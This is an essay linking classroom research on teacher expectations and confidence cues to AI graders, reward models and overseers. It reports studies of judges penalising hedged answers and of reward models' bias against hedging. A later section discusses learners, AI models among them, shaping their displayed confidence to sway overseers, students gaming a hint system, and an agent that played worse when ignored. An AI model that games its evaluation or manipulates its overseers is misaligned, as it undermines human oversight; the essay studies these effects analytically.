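A reviewer who reads a series of answers also forms a view of the learner. Teachers can't see ability directly, so they infer it from what students do, such as raising a hand, answering quickly or looking lost. Psychologists often describe this inference with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. In this model, a judgment is accurate only if the visible cue varies with the hidden trait and the observer gives the cue the right weight. For example, hand-raising is a good cue to knowledge if students who know more raise their hands more often, but a poor one if it mostly reflects how able students believe they are.

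Suppose that in a class of 30, nine students know the material and are confident, six are confident without knowing it, five know it but doubt themselves, and ten neither know it nor feel confident. A teacher who judges by confidence will rate 15 students as able and 15 as weak, but only nine of the first group will be able, and so will five of the second. The confident students are more likely to be able (60% against 33%), but the teacher still misjudges 11 students. More lessons of the same kind would not help, because those 11 would keep giving the same misleading signs, and first impressions tend to last.

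### When confidence and knowledge come apart

Education researchers sort students into profiles by what they know, how able they think they are and how much the subject interests them. Strong students score high on all three and struggling students score low. Overestimating students know relatively little but are confident, underestimating students know a lot but doubt themselves, and uninterested students are capable but don't care for the subject.

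Students' confidence often doesn't match their ability. *Where experience makes a difference* (2024) cites an analysis of about 10,000 German ninth-graders in which around 35% fit a profile of underestimating their own ability, in both mathematics and language arts. According to research reviewed in *Connecting Judgment Process and Accuracy of Student Teachers*, students with high confidence and interest take part more in lessons, regardless of how much they know. Differences in participation can therefore make overestimating students look strong and underestimating students look as if they are struggling.

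Teachers tend to assume these traits go together. Südkamp, Praetorius and Spinath (2018), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy concerning consistent and inconsistent student profiles*, compared the test scores and self-reports of 743 students with the judgments of 43 teachers. The students' data showed two consistent profiles and one inconsistent one, while all three profiles in the teachers' judgments were consistent. But the teachers were no more accurate about consistent students than about inconsistent ones, so the assumption of consistency can't explain all their mistakes.

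In the experiment in *Connecting Judgment Process and Accuracy of Student Teachers*, 43 student teachers watched an 11-minute video of an eighth-grade maths lesson in which letters marked five students, one from each profile. They then matched the students to the profiles, using each profile once. All 43 gave the "strong" label to one of the two confident students, but 65% gave it to the overestimating student and only 35% to the strong one, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random. About a third also mistook the underestimating student for the struggling one.

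A single student represented each profile, so these percentages partly reflect how hard those particular students were to tell apart. The video also left out the period when students worked alone, which might have exposed gaps in their knowledge.

### What experienced teachers notice

An earlier eye-tracking experiment used the same video to compare 33 novices with eight experienced teachers. Participants could name a second choice for each student, worth half a point if right, but 57% of the novices and half of the experienced teachers still scored nothing for the overestimating student. All eight experienced teachers recognised the uninterested student, compared with 64% of the novices.

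The experienced teachers averaged 3.39 points out of 5 and the novices 2.47, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The experienced teachers did significantly better on each of the three inconsistent profiles, with p-values between 0.035 and 0.048, but none of these results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five profiles. There were only eight experienced teachers, so one person's answer changes the group's percentage by 12.5 points.

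Novice teachers cited hand-raising and the quality of answers as reasons for their judgments more often than experienced teachers did. During a lively question-and-answer scene, the two groups looked at the students in much the same way. In a quieter scene, where students compared their work with the solutions, experienced teachers looked more often than novices did at the struggling, underestimating and uninterested students, but not at the overestimating student, whom half of the experienced teachers misjudged. Even experienced teachers may see little reason to look again at a student who appears to be following.

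*Where experience makes a difference* added 11 experienced teachers to the original eight and compared them with 24 of the novices. The table gives average scores, where 1 means everyone in the group identified the student correctly on the first attempt.

| Student | Novices | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Overestimating | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Underestimating | 0.50 | 0.76 |
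| Struggling | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Uninterested | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The overall advantage of experience was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and no single profile showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Most of the participants had taken part in the earlier experiment, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Novices explained their judgment of the overestimating student by saying that the student often raised a hand and gave good answers, as a strong student would. Experienced teachers also noticed the raised hand, but they judged the answers poor and saw that the student worked slowly and got help from a neighbour. The student's confident manner may have improved the novices' opinion of the answers. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which the judgment of one trait influences the judgment of another.

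Listening closely to what students say is one way teachers can avoid mistaking confidence for ability. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) reviews research on how people guess each other's thoughts. People guess better when they know the other person, have accurate knowledge of similar people, and use the person's words. For example, a student labels the point 3/4 on a number line as 7/8 because she has counted every dash instead of starting from zero. A teacher who knows this common mistake can recognise it from the answer, however sure the student sounds. But Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this kind of accuracy in teachers during lessons.

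### The same answer with and without a hedge

The effect of expressed confidence is easier to isolate in graders of AI output, because researchers can reword an answer without changing its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of doubt or certainty to each of 2,000 answers to factual questions. Five AI judges then decided whether each answer was right, with a reference answer to compare it against. The table shows their verdicts on the answers GPT-4 wrote.

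| AI judge | Right answers accepted, plain / hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 67.9% / 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 85.3% / 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five judges harsher on both right and wrong answers. In a test with only wrong answers, Llama-3-8B's bias would have looked like an improvement. Hedges barely affected human judges who had the same kind of reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although this test used only 100 answers and nine people.

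The bias against hedged answers can also reverse a judgment of which model is better. When Llama-3-70B compared plain answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone, that fell to 22.8%. Llama-3-70B had barely reacted to hedges when it had a reference answer, so it may rely more on wording when it has less other information.

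Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in a reward model and in the human preferences used to train it. They gave the reward model only the openings of answers to questions about capital cities, so its scores could reflect only wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In four datasets of human preferences, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seemed to dislike doubt more than they liked emphatic confidence. But the texts also differed in content, so people may have rejected the hedged ones because they contained more mistakes.

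Newer experiments that hold the content fixed still find a penalty for hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score equivalent job-interview answers in hedged and confident versions. The confident versions averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25.6%, but relative to the confident score it is about 20%. The models' reasons cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. That gap could be due to chance, but a halo effect, in which hedging makes the same content seem less detailed, would produce the same pattern.

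In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others direct. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

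The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They took the average internal activity that hedged answers produced in each model and subtracted the average for direct answers. This gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. Before the model computed its score, they removed the part of its activity $\mathbf{h}$ that lay along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

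The corrected models favored direct wording on questions where they could pick the right answer and hedged wording where they could not. This suggests they had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

Graders do not always penalise doubt. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well single attributes of a response predict whether an AI judge will prefer it. Assertiveness predicted preferences with 64.9% accuracy and expressions of uncertainty with 55.7%, and judges tended to favour responses with more of either. These are correlations. Depth predicted preferences about as well as assertiveness did, and a thorough response may contain both firm claims and careful qualifications.

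A grader that looks for false claims can even favour hedging, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, includes a safeguard against captions that use systematic hedging to win over the judge. It multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\bigl(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\bigr)$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedges, $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty and $c$ sets the strength. A typical caption of 150 to 300 words may contain one to three hedges for free. If $c$ were 0.1, a caption with two hedges too many would keep 82% of its reward.

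### When an account of careful work backfires

An AI system can also convey confidence by describing how thoroughly it has checked its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call such a description a procedural trace, and in *Beyond Accuracy* they tested how it affects AI overseers. Five overseers reviewed restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as budget, food and service. In each of 19 tasks, one version of the recommendation met every criterion and another violated exactly one. A customer review that revealed the violation was always on screen.

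Some recommendations came with no trace, some with a four-step summary and others with a detailed walk-through. The detailed walk-through also included a claim that one criterion had been rechecked. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the criterion the restaurant failed.

Overseers who saw these traces still rejected more than 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail, and in 98% of those rejections they named the criterion that the restaurant had failed. But when the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, the overseers also rejected more of the correct recommendations, from 39% without a trace to 60% with the most elaborate one.

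Chen and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. If $H$ is the share of wrong recommendations it rejects and $F$ the share of correct ones it rejects, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ (the decision criterion) means the overseer needs less evidence of a problem before it rejects. From no trace to the most elaborate trace, $d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68 while $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious without becoming less able to detect errors.

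The stability of $d'$ depends on very few mistakes. The overseers missed four of 285 wrong recommendations (about 1.4%) without a trace and none with the most elaborate trace. When the detection rate is near 100%, the $z$ scale magnifies such small changes, enough here to offset a 21-point rise in false rejections. Using subtler errors would better test whether traces affect discrimination.

The overseers also differed greatly. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while those of the two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a developer could not use its confidence to filter out the mistakes.

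In about 60% of false rejections, the overseer wrote that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review by restaurant eliminated this objection and cut Qwen's false rejection rate under the most detailed trace from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three open-weight overseers rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed. They sometimes treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

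An overseer like this would underrate a good worker. Suppose 90% of a worker's recommendations are correct. At the average acceptance rates without labels, the overseers would accept about 55% of its recommendations when it shows no trace and 36% when it shows the most elaborate one. The worker would look less able because it described its checks in more detail.

These results seem to conflict with Liu and Gao's experiments, in which false assurances led code auditors to miss security flaws. The tasks may explain the difference, since Liu and Gao's auditors had to notice that a check was missing from the code, whereas Chen and colleagues' overseers could see a review that contradicted the recommendation. False assurances may do more harm when the evidence against them is hard to find.

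### When confidence is fair evidence

Graders have a reasonable defence for paying attention to confidence. If a learner tends to hedge when it is wrong, a hedge is evidence of error. Its strength depends on how often the learner hedges right and wrong answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedge})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

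Suppose half of a learner's answers are right, and it hedges 20% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A hedge then lowers the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 25%. If the learner instead hedges 40% of both, the chance stays at 50%, and a hedge should not change the grader's opinion.

Zhou and colleagues found that confidence was some evidence of correctness in 2023 models. On multiple-choice questions, 53% of answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. If a grader who knows nothing about the subject compares one answer of each kind, and only one is right, picking the confident answer will be correct about 71% of the time, assuming the two answers are independent.

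Whether hedges help people depends on where they fall. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges only on the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% to 74%). In another condition, the AI's internal uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the errors it hedged and by 18 points on correct turns. Neither change was statistically significant, but there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct turns from wrong ones.

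Relying on expressed confidence is not justified when the grader already has better evidence. A judge with a reference answer can check whether a response matches it, so a hedge gives no further evidence of whether the response is correct. A grader of overall quality can fairly prefer a direct right answer to a hedged right one because it is more useful, but that doesn't justify preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged right one.

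Judging ability by expressed confidence also fails when a grader applies what it learned from one group of learners to another. Stated confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers well in Meyer and colleagues' study but barely separated sound from faulty maths steps in Theron's. In job interviews, hedging can be a habit of speech. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3, and other work in which women hedged more even after researchers accounted for confidence and expertise. The average difference is small, but a grader that treats hedges as signs of ignorance will underrate anyone who hedges out of habit.

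Rewarding confidence for its own sake is a mistake, even when confidence is a valid cue to correctness. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with some ability at a task should rank answers in the same order as OpenAI's guidance, which puts confident errors last. A grader that uses confidence as a proxy for correctness instead scores a confident error above a hedged one.

Out of 100 answers, the learner in the example above gives 40 confident right ones, 10 hedged right ones, 20 confident wrong ones and 30 hedged wrong ones. A grader who passes every confident answer and fails every hedged one gets 70 verdicts right, compared with 50 by guessing. The grader also passes 20 wrong answers because they were confident and fails 10 right ones because they were hedged. If those verdicts become training data, they also affect how the learner expresses doubt in future. An overseer who instead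 checked the 40 hedged answers would find 30 of the 50 errors and could pass the 10 answers that were right.

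## How a teacher's expectations persist and shape later feedback

A teacher who assumes a confident student is able may teach that student differently for the rest of the year, for instance by giving them harder material, more chances to answer, more praise or more warmth. Psychologists describe a loop in which the teacher acts on this impression, the student's results move towards it, and the teacher takes those results as proof that it was right. If the impression was initially wrong, the change in results is called an expectancy effect or a self-fulfilling prophecy.

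A teacher's impression can also seem confirmed when the student has not changed. In *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2007) distinguishes the expectancy effect from biased grading, in which a teacher gives identical work a better mark because of who wrote it. Teachers' expectations are also often accurate, so an able student who does well as expected might have done just as well without the expectation.

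### The Pygmalion experiment

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a new test had identified children who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. It was really an ordinary IQ test, and the researchers had picked about a fifth of the children at random. They retested everyone eight months later. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968), they report that the selected children gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4 (p = 0.02).

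| Grade | Number of selected children | Their average gain | Other children's average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Nearly all of the effect came from 19 children in the first two grades. Weighted by the number of selected children, the difference averaged about 12 points in those grades and less than one point in the other four. The researchers suggested that younger children may be easier to influence, or that their teachers had heard less about them and so were more willing to believe the test.

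Critics doubted the measurements. On the reasoning part of the test, even the unselected first and second graders gained 27 points, so young children's scores could rise a lot without any special expectation. The teachers also gave the final test themselves and could have coached the selected children. Jussim points out that five of the selected children had extraordinary gains, including one from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Removing large gains from only one group would shrink any difference, but Jussim also notes in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* that some of the scores were outside the test's valid range.

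Rosenthal and Jacobson reported a conflicting result in a footnote. The same experiment at two schools in the Midwest produced no overall gain in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the selected boys gained more than other boys and the selected girls gained less than other girls, the reverse of the pattern at the first school.

### When teachers already know the student

Later experiments also gave teachers false information about students, with mixed results. Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 such experiments, including the original, in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or between one and two IQ points if the standard deviation is 15. The effect depended heavily on how long teachers had known their students before receiving the false information.

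| Weeks of contact beforehand | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Approximate IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

Teachers who knew their students probably did not believe the researchers. In one experiment, 61% of teachers said the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. The effect also reappeared in seventh grade, when many students had just moved to a new school where the teachers did not know them. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to work harder at persuading them, which may explain part of the pattern.

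These results show that an outsider has trouble replacing an impression the teacher has already formed. They do not show that a teacher's own expectations lose their influence after two weeks. This resistance to outside information protects students from false information, but it could also keep a teacher from correcting a mistaken first impression.

### Expectations in ordinary classrooms

Researchers usually study the expectations teachers form on their own by recording them early in the year, then testing whether they predict later results after accounting for students' earlier achievement. The typical effect is about 0.10 to 0.20. With an effect of 0.15, a student whom the teacher rates one standard deviation too high ends up 0.15 standard deviations ahead of an otherwise similar student, or about two points on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

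Teachers' expectations predict students' results mainly because they are often accurate. Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of their predictive power to accuracy. For example, if expectations correlate at 0.60 with later test scores and their effect on those scores is 0.15, the remaining 0.45 reflects accuracy. For grades, accuracy explains only about half of the predictive power, because teachers' expectations can also bias the grades they give.

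Jussim and Harber (2005) review 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and conclude that expectancy effects in classrooms are real but typically small, and may be more likely to fade than to build up. The effects may be larger for students from stigmatised groups. Even the typical estimates could be too high. In the book chapter *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2019) calculates an average effect of 0.17 when every study counts equally, but 0.07 when larger studies count for more. The gap probably arises because small studies tend to be published only when they happen to find a large effect.

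Teachers' expectations may also predict achievement partly because they are accurate. Speybroeck, Kuppens and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Teachers' Expectations*, followed 3,948 Belgian kindergarten children and found that teachers' expectations accounted for at least part of the link between family background and achievement. But the teachers gave their ratings in February, five months after the first achievement test, so they may have been reporting progress the children had already made.

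Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used North Carolina school records and tried to separate the effect of teachers' expectations from their accuracy as predictions. They found that higher expectations raised test scores in fourth to eighth grade.

### Feedback as a pathway

Teachers' feedback is an obvious way for expectations to affect students. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,026 German first graders in a study also called *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*. Within the first weeks of school, teachers rated how well they expected each child to do. The researchers predicted these ratings from the children's test scores, general cognitive abilities and motivation, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the teacher's error. This overstates the error, since teachers may have noticed real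 strengths that the tests missed.

Children whose teachers overrated them by one standard deviation finished the year 0.21 standard deviations higher in reading and 0.09 higher in maths. The researchers also filmed two to four lessons in each of 19 classes and coded the feedback given to 354 of the children. The share of comments on a child's work that were positive rose by about 3 percentage points for each point by which the teacher overrated the child on a five-point scale.

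This difference in feedback explained very little of the difference in achievement. In maths, overrating a child by one standard deviation went with feedback that was 0.10 standard deviations more positive, and feedback that was one standard deviation more positive went with achievement that was 0.08 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an effect through feedback of 0.008, less than a tenth of the total effect of overrating on achievement in these classes (0.10). In reading, none of the three measured features of feedback predicted achievement.

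A few lessons may be too small a sample of a year's feedback, and the researchers left out comments to the whole class. But earlier research reviewed by Gentrup and colleagues linked expectations and achievement more strongly to a teacher's warmth and to the amount and difficulty of the material than to feedback. *The role of teacher feedback on students' motivation* (Chen, Haw and colleagues, 2026) also notes that recent studies disagree about whether feedback helps achievement.

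### The same step, graded differently

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a learner's past behaviour changes the grade people give a single action. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the person graded the dog on a scale from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

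The dogs followed programmed moves and did not learn. Each dog behaved as described for two runs, and all of them took the long route in the third. For the first step of that run, people with a bad dog gave an average grade of +9.8, people with an alright dog gave −18.3, and people with a good dog gave −10.8. The grades for bad dogs differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

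This is policy-dependent feedback: the grade for an action varies with how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues compare it to a quantity in reinforcement learning called the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current way of behaving, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average value of what the learner usually does there. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the long route 6 and the best route 10. The long route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route.

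The formula gives 0 for a dog that always takes the long route, yet people punished such dogs. They may have compared the long route with the best one, or lost patience when the dog didn't improve. People had heard a description of the dog and also watched it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its reputation from that of its behaviour.

A learner expected to do badly can earn praise for a mediocre action. This can be good teaching if the praise encourages a first improvement and the teacher later asks for more, but the learner has to interpret the praise correctly. TAMER, the method behind the Tetris agent, treats feedback as a judgment of the action that does not depend on the learner's current behaviour, so it may mistake praise for improvement for a sign that the action is good. It can also unlearn a good action if the trainer stops praising that action once the agent has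 mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative that treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour.

Generous praise may also affect what other people think of the learner. *You did incredibly well!*, a study involving primary school teachers, reports that inflated praise can make children from poorer families seem less smart, though more hardworking.

The German teachers gave more positive feedback to children they overrated, whereas the dog trainers were kinder to a learner with a bad record. This may be because the trainers could see exactly what the dog did and graded its improvement. A teacher who listens to a hesitant or partial answer has more room to interpret it, and may hear what they expect from a strong or weak student. A low expectation could therefore raise or lower a grade depending on the task, though neither study tested this explanation.

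### What carries over to AI

The table separates what researchers have measured from what we can only infer about AI systems from the studies described here.

| Point | Measured | Inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | People graded a virtual dog's identical step differently after different earlier behaviour | A grader who knows which model wrote an answer may mark it according to what that model usually does |
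| Task allocation | Teachers' expectations are linked to how much material they give students and how hard it is | Developers may give harder tasks to the models they already rate highly |
| Permission to act alone | Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often | A belief that the agent is able may be one cause |
| Self-image | Students' views of their own ability are linked to their teachers' expectations | No established counterpart in AI models |
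| Reputation | Planted information affected students mainly when teachers did not yet know them | A model's reputation may affect many overseers at once and carry over to its successors |

Biased grading has a more direct effect on a model in training than on a student. An unfair mark doesn't change what a student knows, although the student may react to it. When the mark is used as a reward for a model, the training update changes how likely the model is to repeat the behaviour that was graded, so a biased grade can produce the behaviour the grader expected. This follows from how reinforcement learning works, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from the classroom studies.

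Developers could also lose information by pooling grades from different stages of training. The simple average of the three grades for the dog's step is about −6, a mild punishment, although one group of trainers meant to reward it. A reward model trained on such grades without data on the dog's earlier behaviour could not distinguish the groups.

Expectations can also distort an overseer's records even when they change neither the grades nor the learner. A team that distrusts an agent checks more of its work and so finds more of its errors, just as reviewers find more errors in hedged outputs when they check those most. For example, a team might check all of one agent's work but only a quarter of the work of another, equally reliable agent. If the team counts unchecked work as correct, the first agent appears to make four times as many errors.

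The team could correct this mistake by comparing errors per check. The mistake would be harder to correct if the team had given the distrusted agent only simple tasks, because the team would have no record of how the agent handles difficult ones.

### Where the classroom comparison stops

Students can come to share a teacher's opinion of them, and may then put in more or less effort. Watson, Rubie-Davies and Meissel (2019), in *Mathematics Self-Concept in New Zealand Elementary School Students*, studied children whose teachers had trained in practices associated with high expectations. The children's confidence in their maths ability, which usually falls with age, rose slightly over three years. The training may have helped, but this result alone does not show that it did.

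Nobody has established that a language model forms a comparable view of itself from the way people treat it. A discouraging conversation does not change the model unless developers use it in training, though a product with a memory feature may carry the text into later sessions. Text can affect behaviour within a session. When Saxena and Upadhyay added sentences of doubt to models' reasoning, the models called for a tool more often. A user's low expectations might have a similar effect, but they did not test that. Training could also give a model a lasting habit of hedging or declining, without anything like a student's self-image.

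A student usually gets new teachers over the years, and Jussim and Harber found that expectancy effects do not add up greatly from one teacher to the next. But one AI model can serve millions of sessions, and many of its users will have seen the same reviews and test results, so a mistaken impression could affect a large share of its oversight at once. The same impression could also carry over to a successor with a similar name, even if the new model has different strengths and weaknesses.

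A widely used model also produces far more evidence of its ability than any one student does, so people may correct its reputation sooner. If Raudenbush's result applies here, users should rely less on what others have told them as they gain direct experience with a model. Each new release would then put them back in the position of a teacher who has just met a new class and is most influenced by outside information.

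The classroom figure of 0.10 to 0.20 describes children's test results after months with a teacher, so developers should not use it as an estimate for AI. They could measure the effect of expectations directly by randomly attaching different model names to identical outputs and comparing the grades.

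## How a learner can influence its own evaluation

A learner can benefit or suffer from what its overseer thinks of it. For example, it may need to sound sure to get a good grade, or sound lost to get help. The doubt or confidence it shows can therefore come to depend more on how the overseer reacts than on how likely the learner is to be wrong. This can happen without any intention to mislead, but the cause still matters because it affects what the learner will do when the overseer or the grading changes.

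### How a display comes to suit the overseer

One route is selection by training. If graders prefer firm wording, training can lead a model to sound sure about almost everything. The model can acquire this habit without representing a grader. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that may describe such a habit, in which models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. But graders may not be the cause. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some evidence suggests models' stated confidence imitates the language of their training text.

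A learner can also repeat whatever display has earned rewards before. A pupil who gets the answer by pressing a help button several times will do it again, and will stop if the button stops working. The pupil has to remember what worked but doesn't need to know why.

A learner can also influence its evaluation by modeling the overseer. It predicts how the overseer would react to a hedge or a firm claim, and chooses the one that would have the effect it wants. This can be useful to both sides. Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner estimated what its teacher believed to correct the teacher's mistakes. A learner with other aims could use the same ability to encourage a mistake.

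Different processes can produce the same words, so researchers have to change the circumstances to find out which process produced them. For example, a grader who used to reward firm wording could start rewarding hedges on doubtful answers.

| How the learner came to sound sure | After it learns of the new grading but before it gets any grades | After a few grades |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected a habit | Still sounds sure | Still sounds sure, until further training changes the habit |
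| It follows the reward | Still sounds sure | Starts to hedge |
| It models the overseer | Starts to hedge | Hedges |

In practice the routes overlap. Reinforcement learning is a form of selection, and it can select a general tendency to follow rewards or to model graders. A model that starts to hedge after reading about the new grading may only be treating the text as an instruction. The test is more informative when the grader rewards something the user or developer doesn't want, because following instructions and pleasing the grader then lead to different behaviour.

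### Trainees who save their questions

Medical trainees depend on their supervisors for both help and evaluation. In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied how trainees decide when to ask for help. The researchers observed teams in three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours and conducted 36 longer interviews using video scenes. The 124 participants included residents, medical students, senior doctors and nurses.

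Trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, threatened their credibility. They argued that a request was important, waited for good moments to ask, made a plan before asking, and took some requests to particular team members. They chose when and how to show doubt partly by predicting how it would look to their overseers.

Some of these strategies probably help the supervisor too. A trainee who arrives with a plan gives the supervisor something specific to correct. But a question saved for later may be answered late, and a supervisor who hears only three of a trainee's ten doubts may underestimate how much supervision the trainee needs. Besides credibility, trainees considered the clinical importance of the question, their own skill and wish for independence, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. The study does not measure how often a withheld question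 harmed a patient.

*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research, reports that supervisors encourage trainees to seek support when they give clear guidance on when to call, and discourage them when they complain about earlier calls. Complaints may discourage trainees only when the need for help is not clear-cut. Supervisors have the most to gain from being asked in those cases, because an obvious emergency would prompt a call anyway.

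### Students who click through the hints

Other students ask for help without intending to learn from it. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), watched 70 middle-school students use a maths tutoring program for two class periods. The program gave hints in stages, and some students asked for help quickly and repeatedly until it gave them the answer. Others entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until one was right. The researchers call both behaviours "gaming the system" and did not report them separately.

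Observers saw 24% of the students game the program at least once. The eight who did it most averaged 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for the 53 who were never seen doing it. However, those eight had also started with much lower scores (8% against 49%). Another 24 students had started equally low but were never seen gaming it, and they averaged 68%. That is still 24 points higher than the eight, but with so few students the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

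The students could have behaved this way just by following the reward. They needed to know that repeated requests produced an answer, but did not need to imagine what anyone would think of them.

A run of fast requests is not always a sign of avoidance, though. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) point out that the last hint can serve as a worked example, and that clicking through the earlier hints may be the easiest way to get one. A student who then studies the solution may learn from it. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, cites research in which 30% of students' actions were consecutive requests made too fast for them to read the hints. It also lists beliefs that could discourage students from asking for help, such as "Only weak people ask for help". A program that counts requests could therefore overestimate one student's need and underestimate another's.

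### An agent that played worse when ignored

In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed an agent to react to its trainer, using the same Tetris task and TAMER method that Li and colleagues later used with their uncertainty bar. They expected that an agent that misbehaved when its trainer lost interest would get more feedback and learn more from it.

The agent tracked how often its trainer had recently responded:

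$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 0} 0.2^k\, r_{t-k}}{\sum_{k \ge 0} 0.2^k}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a piece that received feedback and 0 for one that did not, and the sums cover the pieces so far, with most of the weight on the most recent. If a trainer has responded to a long run of pieces and then misses one, $f$ falls from 1 to 0.2. As $f$ fell, the agent became more likely to choose a placement it rated poorly, sometimes the worst available.

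Nineteen people trained an agent that always chose the placement it rated best. Thirty trained an agent that played worse when their own feedback decreased. Another 30 trained an agent that played worse when a different person's feedback had decreased. This third group made it possible to separate the effect of bad play from the effect of bad play that responded to the trainer.

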